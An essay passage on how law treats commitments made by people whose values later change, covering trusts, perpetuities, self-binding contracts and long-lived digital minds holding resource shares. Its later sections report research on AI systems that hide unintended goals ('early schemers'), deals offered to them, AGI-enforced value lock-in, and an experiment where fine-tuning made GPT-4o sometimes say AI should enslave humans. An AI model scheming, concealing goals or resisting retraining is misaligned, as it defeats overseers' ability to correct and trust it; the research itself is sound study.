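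They would also do better if he already had some right to the land. In 1905 the High Court of Australia distinguished the English decision and held a man to a settlement he had signed. He already had rights under a will when he signed, although what he would finally get depended on who outlived whom. So if a family settlement had promised the young Russian the estates on his father's death, he might have had a right he could give away.

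French law was just as discouraging in the nobleman's century. The 1878 wording of Article 943, which Criminocorpus reproduces in *Le Code civil* (2023), limits a lifetime gift to property the giver already owns and voids it for anything he has yet to acquire. Petroff Law Firm's *Article 944 of the French Civil Code* adds that a gift is void if its conditions depend on the giver's will alone. The wife's veto might have satisfied Article 944, but it couldn't have overcome Article 943's bar on giving future property.

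These rules support Beck's objection to the document, and they apply whether or not the young man will be the same self when he inherits.

Owning the property isn't enough to make a promised gift binding either. In 1927 the High Court of Australia dealt with a taxpayer who had promised someone shares but hadn't done all he could to transfer them. The judges refused to complete the gift for him or to save it by treating him as a trustee of the shares. So until a giver has done all he can to transfer the property, he can withdraw for any reason, whether he has lost his faith in socialism or wants a new carriage. The young Russian's safest course would be to wait until he inherits and then sign everything over the same day, if he still wants to.

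### When the peasants have rights of their own

Suppose he had already inherited the land and transferred it to trustees for the families in his villages. In a *trust*, the trustees hold legal title to property and must use it for the beneficiaries. The families could sue the trustees for mismanaging the land. If the trust document gave him no power to take the land back, changing his mind at fifty would not entitle him to it, because it would be other people's property.

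Under Parfit's document, the families' rights would last only until husband and wife agreed to end them. *Legal Notes*, by MacGillivray and Houseman, discusses a section of Britain's Finance Act 1938 under which the giver still owed tax on payments from a settlement that was revocable "with or without the consent of any other person". The tax therefore applied even if the giver needed his wife's consent to take the property back, as though he had never given it away.

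The wife's promise also protects the peasants less than the young man thinks. English courts presume that husbands and wives don't mean their domestic promises to be legally binding, and even if this one were, he could later release her from it. If her power to consent makes her something like a trustee, she can't validly promise beforehand how she will decide, because she must consider the matter afresh when he asks. If the power is hers to use as she likes, she can sign a deed giving it up. Nobody could then revoke the gift, which is what the young man wants.

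### Who can end a trust

Even if a trust's founder can't revoke it, the beneficiaries may want to end it, and English and American judges came to opposite conclusions about whether they can.

Richard Wright left his East India Company stock to trustees, who were to save the dividends until his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier, turned twenty-five, then transfer everything to him. Vautier turned twenty-one, then the age of majority, in March 1841. He was about to marry and wanted money to set himself up in business, so he asked for the stock immediately. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), heard in the High Court of Chancery, the relatives who would otherwise share the stock argued that he had no right to it before twenty-five. Lord Cottenham held that it was already his, because the will set it apart for him at once and named nobody to take it if he died before twenty-five. The delay affected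 only when he could enjoy the stock, and he received it four years early.

Later judges extended the rule, as Wilde (2023) explains in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply to charitable trusts?* Adult beneficiaries of sound mind who together own the whole benefit can now end a trust, whatever its terms, if they all agree. In an 1860 case, a man left trustees his manuscripts and £1,000 towards printing them, hoping the profits would help send his grandson to college. The book might not have sold, and the judge let the grandson take the £1,000 instead. Lawyers generally cite another case from that year to show that a founder can't exclude the rule. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a court can also agree to changes on behalf of children and people not yet born.

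Courts usually justify this by saying that the beneficiaries own the property. Wilde is doubtful, and cites the legal historian John Langbein's argument that the rule has no rational basis. Ownership does seem a weak explanation, since the founder gave Vautier stock with a delay attached, and one could just as well say that Vautier owned only the delayed stock.

Wilbur Claflin's will gave his son Adelbert $10,000 at twenty-one, another $10,000 at twenty-five, and the rest of his share at thirty. After the first payment, Adelbert sued for everything else. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that his interest was "vested and absolute" and that nobody else had any claim on the money. It still made him wait, because a person may attach whatever restrictions he likes to his own property unless they break a rule of law or offend public policy. The court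 added that Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while the trustees held it.

The trust gave Adelbert little protection, because he could sell his interest and his creditors could seize it. The judges replied that his father's restrictions still held even though he hadn't imposed every possible one. A year earlier, in *Sears v. Choate*, they had let a sole owner end his trust because no reason for it remained. But in *Young v. Snow*, which followed *Claflin*, the court called the founder's purpose "immaterial, since he had the right" to give the instructions. The doctrine therefore seems to rest more on deference to the money's original owner than on concern for spendthrift sons.

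Neither Vautier's case nor Adelbert's involved value change. Both founders were dead, and the young men wanted their money sooner, as they probably always had. A living founder who regrets his own trust is a more useful comparison with the Russian. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, the founder and all the beneficiaries can together end an irrevocable trust, even if this defeats one of its material purposes. The North Carolina General Assembly lets them do so without going to court. The Maine Legislature requires a judge to find that ending the trust is in the beneficiaries' best interests. Beneficiaries acting without the founder face a stricter test. The Illinois General Assembly lets them end a trust only if it is no longer needed for any material purpose, which is close to the position in *Claflin*.

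Where a trust founder's consent counts, only his present consent matters. If he wrote down a purpose at twenty-five and dropped it by fifty, it no longer protects the trust, provided that the beneficiaries are willing. After his death, the same purpose can prevail even if all the beneficiaries object. This difference is reasonable, because only a living founder can say that he no longer cares about the purpose.

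The older Russian would then have to persuade the peasants instead of his wife, and in North Carolina someone would also have to represent their children. The peasants would be unlikely to agree unless he paid them. If he had left the land for the relief of the poor in general rather than to particular families, the trust would probably be charitable, and these statutes wouldn't apply.

### How long a founder can keep control

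Wilbur Claflin delayed his son's money by nine years. Without a time limit, a founder could do the same to descendants he will never meet. According to the notes on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, English courts developed the *rule against perpetuities* at the end of the seventeenth century to limit how long future interests in property could take to vest, meaning to definitely belong to someone. The traditional limit was twenty-one years after the death of some person alive when the gift took effect.

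If a man leaves land to "the first of my descendants to become a doctor", three centuries might pass before there is one. Under the traditional rule, that possibility alone made the gift fail at the outset. Section 5 of the 2009 Act replaced the old period with 125 years "and no other period", whatever the founder writes. A textbook supplement from Oxford University Press explains that courts now "wait and see". The gift fails only if no descendant becomes a doctor within that time. The Act covers most trusts that took effect on or after 6 April 2010.

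The law firm Birkett Long says in *New act gives flexibility* that the rule is meant to stop people from tying up land and assets forever. Land that nobody can sell is hard to put to better use. Fairness between generations is also a concern, because if every owner could bind all later ones, the first to write a settlement could leave later owners with nothing to decide.

Several American states have abolished or greatly extended the perpetuity limit, largely to attract trust business. South Dakota abolished it in 1983 and Delaware did so for most trusts of personal property in 1995, while Florida raised its limit to 1,000 years in 2022. This matters more in the United States than it would in England, where beneficiaries can usually end a trust that no longer makes sense if they are all adults and agree. In a state that follows *Claflin*, the founder's purpose can prevent beneficiaries from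 ending the trust, and may do so indefinitely if there is no perpetuity period.

The rule also distinguishes Parfit's Russian socialist from the young reactionary who wants to keep the estates out of the peasants' hands forever. Once the socialist completes his gift, the peasants own the land, so there is no distant interest for the rule to strike down. The reactionary would have to control what generations of later owners do with the land, which the rule exists to prevent. Because only the socialist gives up control, judges can treat the two men differently without preferring socialism.

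Charitable trusts may last forever, so some outlive their purpose. Courts can then redirect the money under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from the law French for "as near as possible". A Boston abolitionist left money to turn public feeling against slavery, but the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before his trustees had spent it. In 1867 a Massachusetts court let the money go towards educating freed slaves. In England, the Charities Act 2011 also allows a change where the old purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property. Whoever makes the change must consider the spirit of the original gift and current social and economic conditions.

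In the abolitionist's case, the judges applied a dead man's values to facts he couldn't have known, as Pettigrew's average does with the values of earlier selves. This kind of redirection suits the version of the Russian's story in which the gift would leave the peasants with ruinous debts. It doesn't help an heir who simply dislikes what the founder cared about.

### Binding one's own person

Courts let people give away everything they own, but not themselves. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) considers someone who agrees to be sold as a slave, and argues that freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free" (quoted in *John Stuart Mill*, Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive). Mill reasons that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable, or at least bearable.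 But someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, so the reason for respecting the choice no longer applies.

According to the archive, Mill never says whether the same argument rules out suicide, which also ends a person's liberty. That is a fair difficulty, and military service raises a smaller one, since recruits give up much of their freedom and nobody thinks their enlistment is void. The point about evidence applies more easily to other cases. A choice made at twenty-five is evidence of what the person could bear then, but it is weaker evidence of what they can bear at fifty, particularly if their values have changed. A contract for life relies on that evidence long after it is out of date.

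Mill also discusses the Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that agreements about personal relations or services should be legally binding only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring it. Mill thought this too simple. If you encourage somebody to build their life around your promise, you have obligations that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored." A wife who gave up her career for her husband's sake has a claim on him even if his values have changed completely.

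When someone breaks a promise to work, the law can protect the employer who relied on it without forcing the person to do the job. In 1852 the singer Johanna Wagner, who had agreed to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, accepted a better offer from a rival. The Lord Chancellor barred her from singing for the rival but wouldn't order her to sing for Lumley. British statute law now forbids courts to make an employee work. A person whose convictions have changed can therefore leave, but the employer can still claim money for the breach and needn't bear the whole loss.

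Debts can also trap a person, and bankruptcy limits this. In England most bankrupts receive a discharge after a year, which frees them from most of their debts, though not from fines or debts they incurred by fraud. American courts won't enforce a clause in which a borrower gives up the right to a future discharge, even if agreeing to it would get him a cheaper loan.

One possible explanation for this is that borrowers don't understand what they are signing. Duncan Kennedy (1982), in *Distributive and Paternalist Motives in Contract and Tort Law*, argues instead that paternalism is based on empathy or love and can be justified even when the person is capable of deciding. On that view, a judge can accept that the borrower was competent at twenty-five and still refuse to leave him with the result at fifty. It is easy to feel this empathy for a ruined debtor, but few people would feel it for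 a landowner who has to live on slightly less.

### Which limits come from value change

One way to sort these rules is to imagine that nobody's values ever changed and ask which rules lawmakers would still want.

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | Would it still be needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed gifts stand | The recipient | Yes, because givers also regret gifts when they run short of money |
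| Courts don't enforce unpaid promises to give | The giver | Less often |
| Perpetuity periods | Later owners | Yes, because later owners are different people anyway |
| Redirecting charitable trusts | Those whom the charity serves | Yes, because circumstances change |
| No slavery contracts or forced labour | The person who agreed | Yes, but for fewer people |
| Bankruptcy discharge | The debtor and dependants | Yes, because most bankrupts lack the money, not the will, to pay |

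Value change is only part of the reason for each of these rules. A servant whose values never change still needs a way to leave a cruel master. But value change strengthens the case for the rules that protect the person who made the commitment, because it makes a lifelong bargain worse for people who had no reason to regret it when they signed.

No court in these cases measured how much anyone had changed. If a new outlook were enough to cancel a debt, a borrower could avoid repaying by converting to a religion that disapproves of interest, and the lender would have to prove that the conversion was insincere. Rules about ages, signatures and years avoid that inquiry, but they treat a whim and a conversion alike. They also make Parfit's question about connectedness irrelevant to the outcome. A man who completes a gift of land on his twenty-fifth birthday and regrets it the following week has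 no better claim to the land than one who regrets it after thirty years, because in both cases it belongs to somebody else.

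## Shares of future resources held for centuries by humans and digital minds

Property law does not need to address most changes of heart because owners die. A man who regrets a gift at fifty has perhaps forty years left to live with it. After he dies, his heirs decide what to do with whatever he kept, and perpetuity periods limit how long his instructions can bind them. Someone who lived for a thousand years could outlast any of these periods and still regret what she had signed.

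Some people who write about advanced AI think humans and digital minds may one day own resources for centuries. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman list "extreme longevity" among the things AI could give humans. They also suggest that a person could survive as a computer emulation of their brain, much as people survive a coma. Another of their propositions, all of which they offer tentatively, is that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which would still come to many thousands of stars. A *share* here means a portion of this kind, which its holder gets to direct.

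### A thousand years of small changes

Suppose that Vera receives a share, and that 95 per cent of her core values survive each decade. After a century she keeps 0.95¹⁰ of them, or about 60 per cent. After a thousand years she keeps 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. She has lost half of them after about 135 years, but she loses only about one part in 70,000 each day, so the chain of links that Parfit calls continuity never breaks. By his definition she is the same person throughout, as long as nobody copies her.

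The 95 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If Vera kept 99 per cent of her values each decade, she would still have 90 per cent of them after a century and 37 per cent after a thousand years. The calculation also assumes that values disappear at a steady rate and never return, but people's values may change more slowly with age, and people may go back to the religion of their childhood.

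At the first rate, a man would keep about 88 per cent of his values between twenty-five and fifty. That fits Beck's complaint that the Russian nobleman still had a great deal in common with the young man who wanted to free the land. After a thousand years, Vera would no longer have much in common with her younger self.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital mind, one that runs on a computer, might think thousands of times faster than a human. They argue that the benefit of a longer life depends on how much time the mind experiences. If value drift also depends on experienced time, a mind running a thousand times faster than Vera could experience her thousand years in one calendar year, and a rule that counted calendar centuries would be useless for it.

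### Which Vera directs the share

At forty, Vera cares about forests more than anything. She hands her share to a steward, which could be a foundation or an AI system, and gets it to promise to spend the share on forests whatever she says later. After a thousand years, she would rather spend it on music and asks the steward to let her.

If Parfit is right, the steward owes its promise to the young Vera, and the older Vera can't cancel it. Beck objected that the Russian's wife would have changed too, but that doesn't help Vera if her steward is a machine that has stayed the same. He also argued, more mildly, that a later self keeps some power of release, in proportion to what still connects it with the earlier one. This has the strange result that Vera's instructions would become harder to cancel as they got older, when they are most likely to be out of date. A request from her to cancel them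 would remove 95 per cent of the steward's obligation after ten years, 60 per cent after a century, and less than 1 per cent after a thousand years.

Parfit's view also casts doubt on Vera's right to the share. The Vera of 1,040 looks more like a distant heir of the woman who received it than like that woman herself, and other people might ask why she should have it instead of them. If the share instead belongs to the whole person, as a defender of Parfit could say of the Russian's estates, the old Vera has as much right to direct it as the young Vera had.

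Under the current-values rule, Vera decides how her share is used at every age, and nobody has to measure how much she has changed. But the rule makes long projects harder to fund. An oak wood takes centuries to mature, and neither the foresters nor the young Vera could be sure that the older Vera would keep paying for it. If the young Vera wanted the wood to last, she would have to give the money away outright.

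Pettigrew's weighted average would count all of Vera's selves. Suppose it gives equal weight to each of the ten centuries she has lived, and each self's utility is the logarithm of the portion spent on her own cause, so that spending is proportional to the weights. Her first-century self would then direct a tenth of the share. If the weights instead follow connectedness, with 95 per cent retained each decade, that self would direct only about 0.4 per cent, and her selves from the last hundred years would direct about 40 per cent.

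These sums leave out her future selves, which Pettigrew also counts. If her life has no known end, she can't give them all equal weight, because the weights must sum to one and infinitely many equal weights can't. Pettigrew leaves her to choose how the weights differ.

### Minds that people can copy, edit or design

Vera's values changed without anyone planning it. Someone could rewrite a digital mind's values in an afternoon, or its maker could give it any values from the start.

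Bostrom and Shulman observe that we hold a man responsible for what he did twenty years ago, and that two copies of an AI system made this morning may be more alike than he and his younger self. They suggest that related copies could therefore share rights and responsibilities, such as a reputation or the ownership of an invention. They would also let the law treat copies differently from other minds with the same moral status. For example, if someone illegally mass-produced a mind, the state might limit the copies' political power so that nobody gained by making them.

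They list both benefits and dangers of editing one's own motives. A mind that could do this might get rid of an addiction, protect its ideals from "momentary temptation", or make promises that it would reliably keep. But employers, churches or political movements might press people to edit themselves, and governments might edit them by force to make them loyal. People might also misjudge a change, and their new motives could then make them unwilling to undo it.

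They don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, but they don't trust its consent. A maker can engineer a mind to agree to almost anything, including a miserable life, and a single compliant worker could copy itself into an underclass.

In the earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether humans may design digital minds that will always support human property rights. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving everything to digital minds that get far more well-being out of them, and giving 99.99 per cent to such minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The third option is nearly as good as possible for someone who wants the most total well-being. By ordinary human standards, it might also be 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, because the total would be so vast. This division would be hard to maintain once digital minds far outnumber humans and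 could vote to take the remainder.

They suggest creating a majority of digital minds that want to keep the arrangement. They recognise that people would object to engineering human children in this way, but reply that a programmer has to choose some motives for an AI, whereas parents can leave a child's genes to chance, and that a well-designed mind needn't have suppressed wishes that conflict with its loyalty. These are fair points about the individual mind. But the scheme would also bind a whole society as the young Russian tried to bind himself, and more thoroughly, because nobody in it would ever ask for release.

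### Keeping values fixed on purpose

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this century's decisions could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill takes his definition of *lock-in* from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and are much less uncertain afterwards. The feature needn't stay constant. *Global value lock-in* means that all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before, and their values are very unlikely to move outside that range.

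According to Forethought's essay, values have kept changing partly because people die, can't fully control what their children value, and can't build institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might make such institutions possible. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in several places. As later versions learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check them, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

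A private holder could use the same method on a smaller scale. Vera's steward could keep a stored copy of itself, trained on everything she said at forty, and consult it whenever the instructions were unclear. This would be better than having a court guess at a dead founder's intentions. But many foolish trusts end because the trustees lose interest or the wording stops making sense, and Vera's trust would never end for those reasons, even if it were foolish.

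The plan depends on giving an AI a goal and checking that the AI keeps it, which nobody can yet do reliably. But MacAskill thinks control needn't be complete at the start. A group that is sure of power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A steward with a modest legal mandate could similarly lobby to extend it.

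MacAskill also thinks that the first division of resources could last. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first, by arriving or by winning an auction, can keep them. The owners might also be immortal. Max Planck is supposed to have said that science advances one funeral at a time, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If it does, a society of immortal owners might have trouble improving, even if each of them were free to change their mind.

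### Copies that come to disagree

If Vera is now an emulation and makes one copy of herself, both minds remember being forty and receiving the share. By Parfit's definition neither is Vera, because both are continuous with her in the same way. He still thought that dividing like this could be about as good as surviving. Korsgaard would presumably count two agents, since each has its own life to lead.

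The holders of these shares may soon want different things. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an AI that sends a clone to explore another solar system at close to the speed of light. Less time passes for the clone on the journey than for the original. If their preferences depend on how much time has passed, the clone returns wanting different trade-offs from the original, though neither has reconsidered anything.

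Suppose one Vera still loves forests, while the other has turned to music and then makes eight more copies of herself. If every copy gets an equal portion, the nine musical Veras direct 90 per cent of the share. If each Vera can divide only her own portion, the forest-lover keeps half and each musical Vera gets a ninth of the other half, or 5.6 per cent of the share. The second method is fairer because nobody gains by making more copies of herself. It resembles Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies.

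The method needs two additions. The law should not pass a deleted copy's share to the surviving copies, because each would then gain by getting rid of the others. And if a thief copies Vera without her consent, the thief, not Vera, should pay for the stolen copy's housing and living expenses.

Each Vera can reasonably release the steward from the promise for her own portion. But if the promise protects a single ancient forest, which can't be divided, one Vera's release would defeat the other's wishes. Requiring them all to agree, as the beneficiaries of an English trust must, would keep the forest standing, though it would also let one copy out of a thousand hold the rest to an instruction none of them wants.

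All this assumes that we can count Veras. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critical reply to the *Propositions*, finds some of them "Too conservative, too anthropomorphic", as if someone were adapting a declaration of human rights without noticing how much had changed. If the copies merged their memories every night, or ran for an hour and then stopped, it would be unclear how many holders there were, and dividing a share among them might make no sense.

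### When someone else edits the holder

Now suppose the company whose computers run Vera's mind edits her so that she cares about the company above all else. She asks the steward to transfer her share to the company. She is calm, reasons well, and sincerely endorses the request.

The Russian whose relatives lied to him could read the hidden letters and reconsider. But telling Vera the truth may achieve nothing, because she would judge the news by the values the company gave her, and she might be grateful for them. So the steward needs evidence from outside her present mind. Digital minds have an advantage over humans here, since somebody may have kept a backup. Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind should examine later changes and their effects, then approve or veto them.

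The steward could run a saved copy of Vera, show her a year of the edited Vera's life, and ask what she thinks. It should use the latest backup from before the edit, not the one from when she was forty. The older copy might veto centuries of ordinary change along with the tampering, and the procedure would then become the original-values rule. The saved Vera might also approve of some edits, such as one the company made to cure her depression.

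Whoever keeps the backups and decides what to show the saved Vera would have great power over the result, so the company can't have that role. The saved Vera is also a new person once she wakes up to be a witness, and she presumably doesn't want to be switched off afterwards.

A veto also doesn't settle what should happen to the edited Vera. Suppose nobody discovers the edit for fifty years, and by then she has friends and work. Changing her back against her will would repeat the original wrong. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. By the same reasoning, an edited mind deserves as much protection as one whose values drifted. But ownership, unlike moral status, depends on history, so the steward can refuse to pay the company while she keeps her life and her opinions.

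A designed mind has no earlier self to consult, and its maker chose its original values, so honouring them means obeying the maker. If every new mind received a share, a company could produce a million minds that wanted only to give their shares to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, for reproduction in general, that would-be parents might post a bond large enough to provide for their offspring. Makers of digital minds could likewise fund new shares themselves, and would then have little to gain from producing such minds.

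### When the holder edits itself

If Vera can edit herself, she may not need a steward's promise, because at forty she could make sure she will always love forests.

Miller and Yampolskiy show how this could work against temptation. Their agent reverses its plans, as Strotz's spender does, because it divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait. On Monday it prefers 30 on Wednesday (30 ÷ 3 = 10) to 16 on Tuesday (16 ÷ 2 = 8), but on Tuesday it takes the 16, since the 30 then counts for only 15. The agent can prevent this on Monday by editing its preferences so that the divisor also includes the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday the two rewards then count for 8 and 10, as they did on Monday, and the agent waits for the 30.

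The edit does the same thing as Pettigrew's app, and Vera could hardly object to it. But they also describe an agent that makes its future self less intelligent, or gives it poor information, so that the future self will defer to the plans of an earlier self it knows was cleverer. If Vera had done this, she would go along with the forests only because she no longer trusted herself to disagree.

MacAskill's Forethought essay imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could shake it, and a believer who chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep wanting it. Such preferences are self-protecting, because any attempt to remove them would go against them. The zealot will never ask for release or feel the conflict between past and present that troubled the Russian, but only because he has made sure that no later self will disagree.

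Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies fairly well here, since a zealot who permanently edits his own mind gives up his freedom to reconsider for the rest of a very long life. Bystanders also have more at stake than they would if he became a slave, because he will keep directing his share of resources. A reasonable rule would let people strengthen their resolve as they like, provided that they can undo it. It would require them to wait before doing anything permanent, and to consult a saved state from before the edit at regular intervals. The saved version of the zealot would probably approve, though, since he was already a zealot when it was made.

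Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. This is good advice, but a person who already wants to be certain forever has little reason to take it.

### What people would gain under each rule

If shares follow current values, anyone who can change a holder's mind can gain control of her whole share at any time. People already spend a great deal on influencing the rich. Influencing an immortal owner of thousands of stars would bring a far larger reward, and if the owner is a digital mind, editing her values might be far more reliable than flattery. The risk is greater for minds that can be copied. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could practise on an exact copy of a digital mind until a method worked, then use it on all the other copies.

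If the steward follows only the values Vera held when she signed, nobody can gain by changing her values later. Relatives, churches and companies would instead try to influence her when she signs, and afterwards try to influence the people who interpret her instructions. The first generation would also go on deciding everything. After a thousand years, the values Vera held at forty would govern her whole share, although she had kept under 1 per cent of them, and people born later would live among resources controlled by tastes their elders no longer held.

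Still, some binding commitments are worth making despite that drawback. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values resources by their logarithm, it would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. But the two sides can agree to split the resources only while neither knows who will win, so they would lose the deal if they waited until they had reflected on their values.

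The same goes for a deal between individuals. Suppose Vera promises Bill part of her share if one thing happens, and he promises her part of his if another does. The deal is worthless if the loser can get out of it by saying that their values have changed. Bill has a claim of his own, like peasants who had paid for the land. So a rule that loosens Vera's old instructions over time should apply only to what she decided alone, not to what she owes other people. The same essay mentions expiry dates as a way to make large agreements more modest, and these have the advantage that both sides accept them in advance.

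### Freeing a share in stages

One compromise would free 20 per cent of what is still bound at the end of each century. The steward would follow Vera's original instructions for the bound part, and Vera would direct the rest. After five centuries, 0.8⁵ of the share, or about a third, would still be bound.

| Centuries since she signed | Original values Vera still holds | Portion still bound | Portion she directs freely |
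|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% | 89% |

The schedule frees resources more slowly than Vera's values change. To match a drift of 5 per cent a decade, it would have to free 40 per cent each century. But there are reasons to go slowly. The young Vera may have wanted something that takes centuries, and a slow schedule lets funding for the forests decline gradually and predictably instead of ending suddenly.

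Releasing the share in portions also makes tampering less rewarding. Someone who edits Vera in the first century gains nothing until the century ends, and then only a fifth of the share. But the protection weakens with time. By the fifth century, two thirds of the share is available if she hasn't spent any of it, and an attacker who is also immortal can wait until then. So the steward would still need to consult a saved state before releasing each portion.

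A larger question is whether Vera may bind the freed part again. If she does so every time under the same rule, her whole share is bound at the end of each century, so her self in each century decides about exactly 20 per cent of it. After five centuries, her forty-year-old self would still control 33 per cent, her next four selves 8, 10, 13 and 16 per cent, and her present self 20 per cent. This divides control fairly evenly among her successive selves, except that the first has more. But it leaves her present self in control of only a fifth of her own share, and it seems better to let her leave the freed part unbound.

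If the bound part earns 1 per cent a year and the steward spends none of it, it grows to about 2.7 times its original size in a century. After losing a fifth, it is still more than twice its original size. Vera's old instructions would therefore apply to an ever larger amount, even though that amount would be a shrinking fraction of the share. To prevent this growth, the rule could require the steward to spend the income.

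The schedule does nothing about the zealot, who gets back 20 per cent of what remains each century and spends it as he would have at the start. If many holders fix their values in this way, the first generation keeps ruling even without binding instructions. The only way to prevent this is to limit how long anyone may hold a share and give the remainder to people who came later. This would be a perpetuity rule applied to living holders, which is much harder to justify than the ordinary kind because it takes property from someone who is still using it.

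### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers already want to offer AI systems something like a share of future resources. *Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 proposal from Redwood Research, considers AI systems that hide goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might be too weak to seize power but able to help prevent stronger ones from doing so, and humans could offer it something in return. The main difficulty is making a promise that the system has reason to believe. If it thinks there is only an even chance that humans will keep the promise, and it values resources in proportion to their amount, humans must offer twice as much as they would if it were certain.

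A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for offering AI systems a share of future resources "extremely strong" when each additional star matters less to them than the last, since a tiny portion of the future would satisfy them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what such a deal would look like and whether it is worth considering.

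Suppose a developer makes a promise of this kind to a model, then trains the model further and retires the old version. Ten years later, the developer asks the new version whether it still wants payment, and it says no. Under the current-values rule, the developer is free of the promise. But the developer made the new version and could have trained it to give that answer, as if the Russian's wife could have rewritten her husband's opinions before asking him to release her. A later release counts for very little when the promisor controls the recipient's values, so the case for the original-values rule is strongest here.

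Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AI systems are in a "very vulnerable epistemic position" because humans control so much about them. A system that knows this might sensibly refuse any promise that its successor could cancel.

The LessWrong version of the proposal includes the claim that successors will by default have goals similar enough to their predecessors'. If so, paying the successor would be nearly as good as paying the original. One experiment is a reason for caution. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave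 humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model never did. On a broader set of questions they had fixed beforehand, the figure was about 6 per cent. The effect almost disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

A narrow change in training therefore altered answers on quite different subjects, apparently because of the intention the examples implied. It doesn't follow that the model's values changed the way Vera's do. Most of its answers were still ordinary, and a model that praises tyranny one time in five may be inconsistent rather than committed to new values. But a developer who promised something to the earlier model couldn't assume that the retrained one could represent it.

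The obvious precaution is to keep the earlier version of a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running them on this. They also suggest that society might owe early systems compensation for the restrictions it placed on them, and could pay it once the dangerous period has passed. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said that it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about the development of later ones, though it didn't promise to act on these. Someone applying the original-values rule would need this kind of record of what a particular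 version said at a particular time.

No court will hear a complaint from a stored model, so storing the model doesn't by itself make a promise to it enforceable. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer makes its promise to a human whom the AI trusts and who can go to court to enforce it. The AI needs to believe only that this person will keep their word and that courts will continue to enforce ordinary contracts between humans. But the trusted person could release the developer, and after thirty years their values may have changed too. The contract should therefore name several people and require the stored model's agreement before any of them can release the developer.

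*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes focusing on deals that both sides can complete and check soon, instead of trying to make long-term human promises more believable. For example, a developer could give a model extra computing time or donate to a cause the model names. If the developer does this within a month, before anyone retrains the model, there is no question about which version should benefit. A share of resources that don't exist yet can't be delivered that soon, so whoever promises one to an AI system will have to specify which version can collect it.
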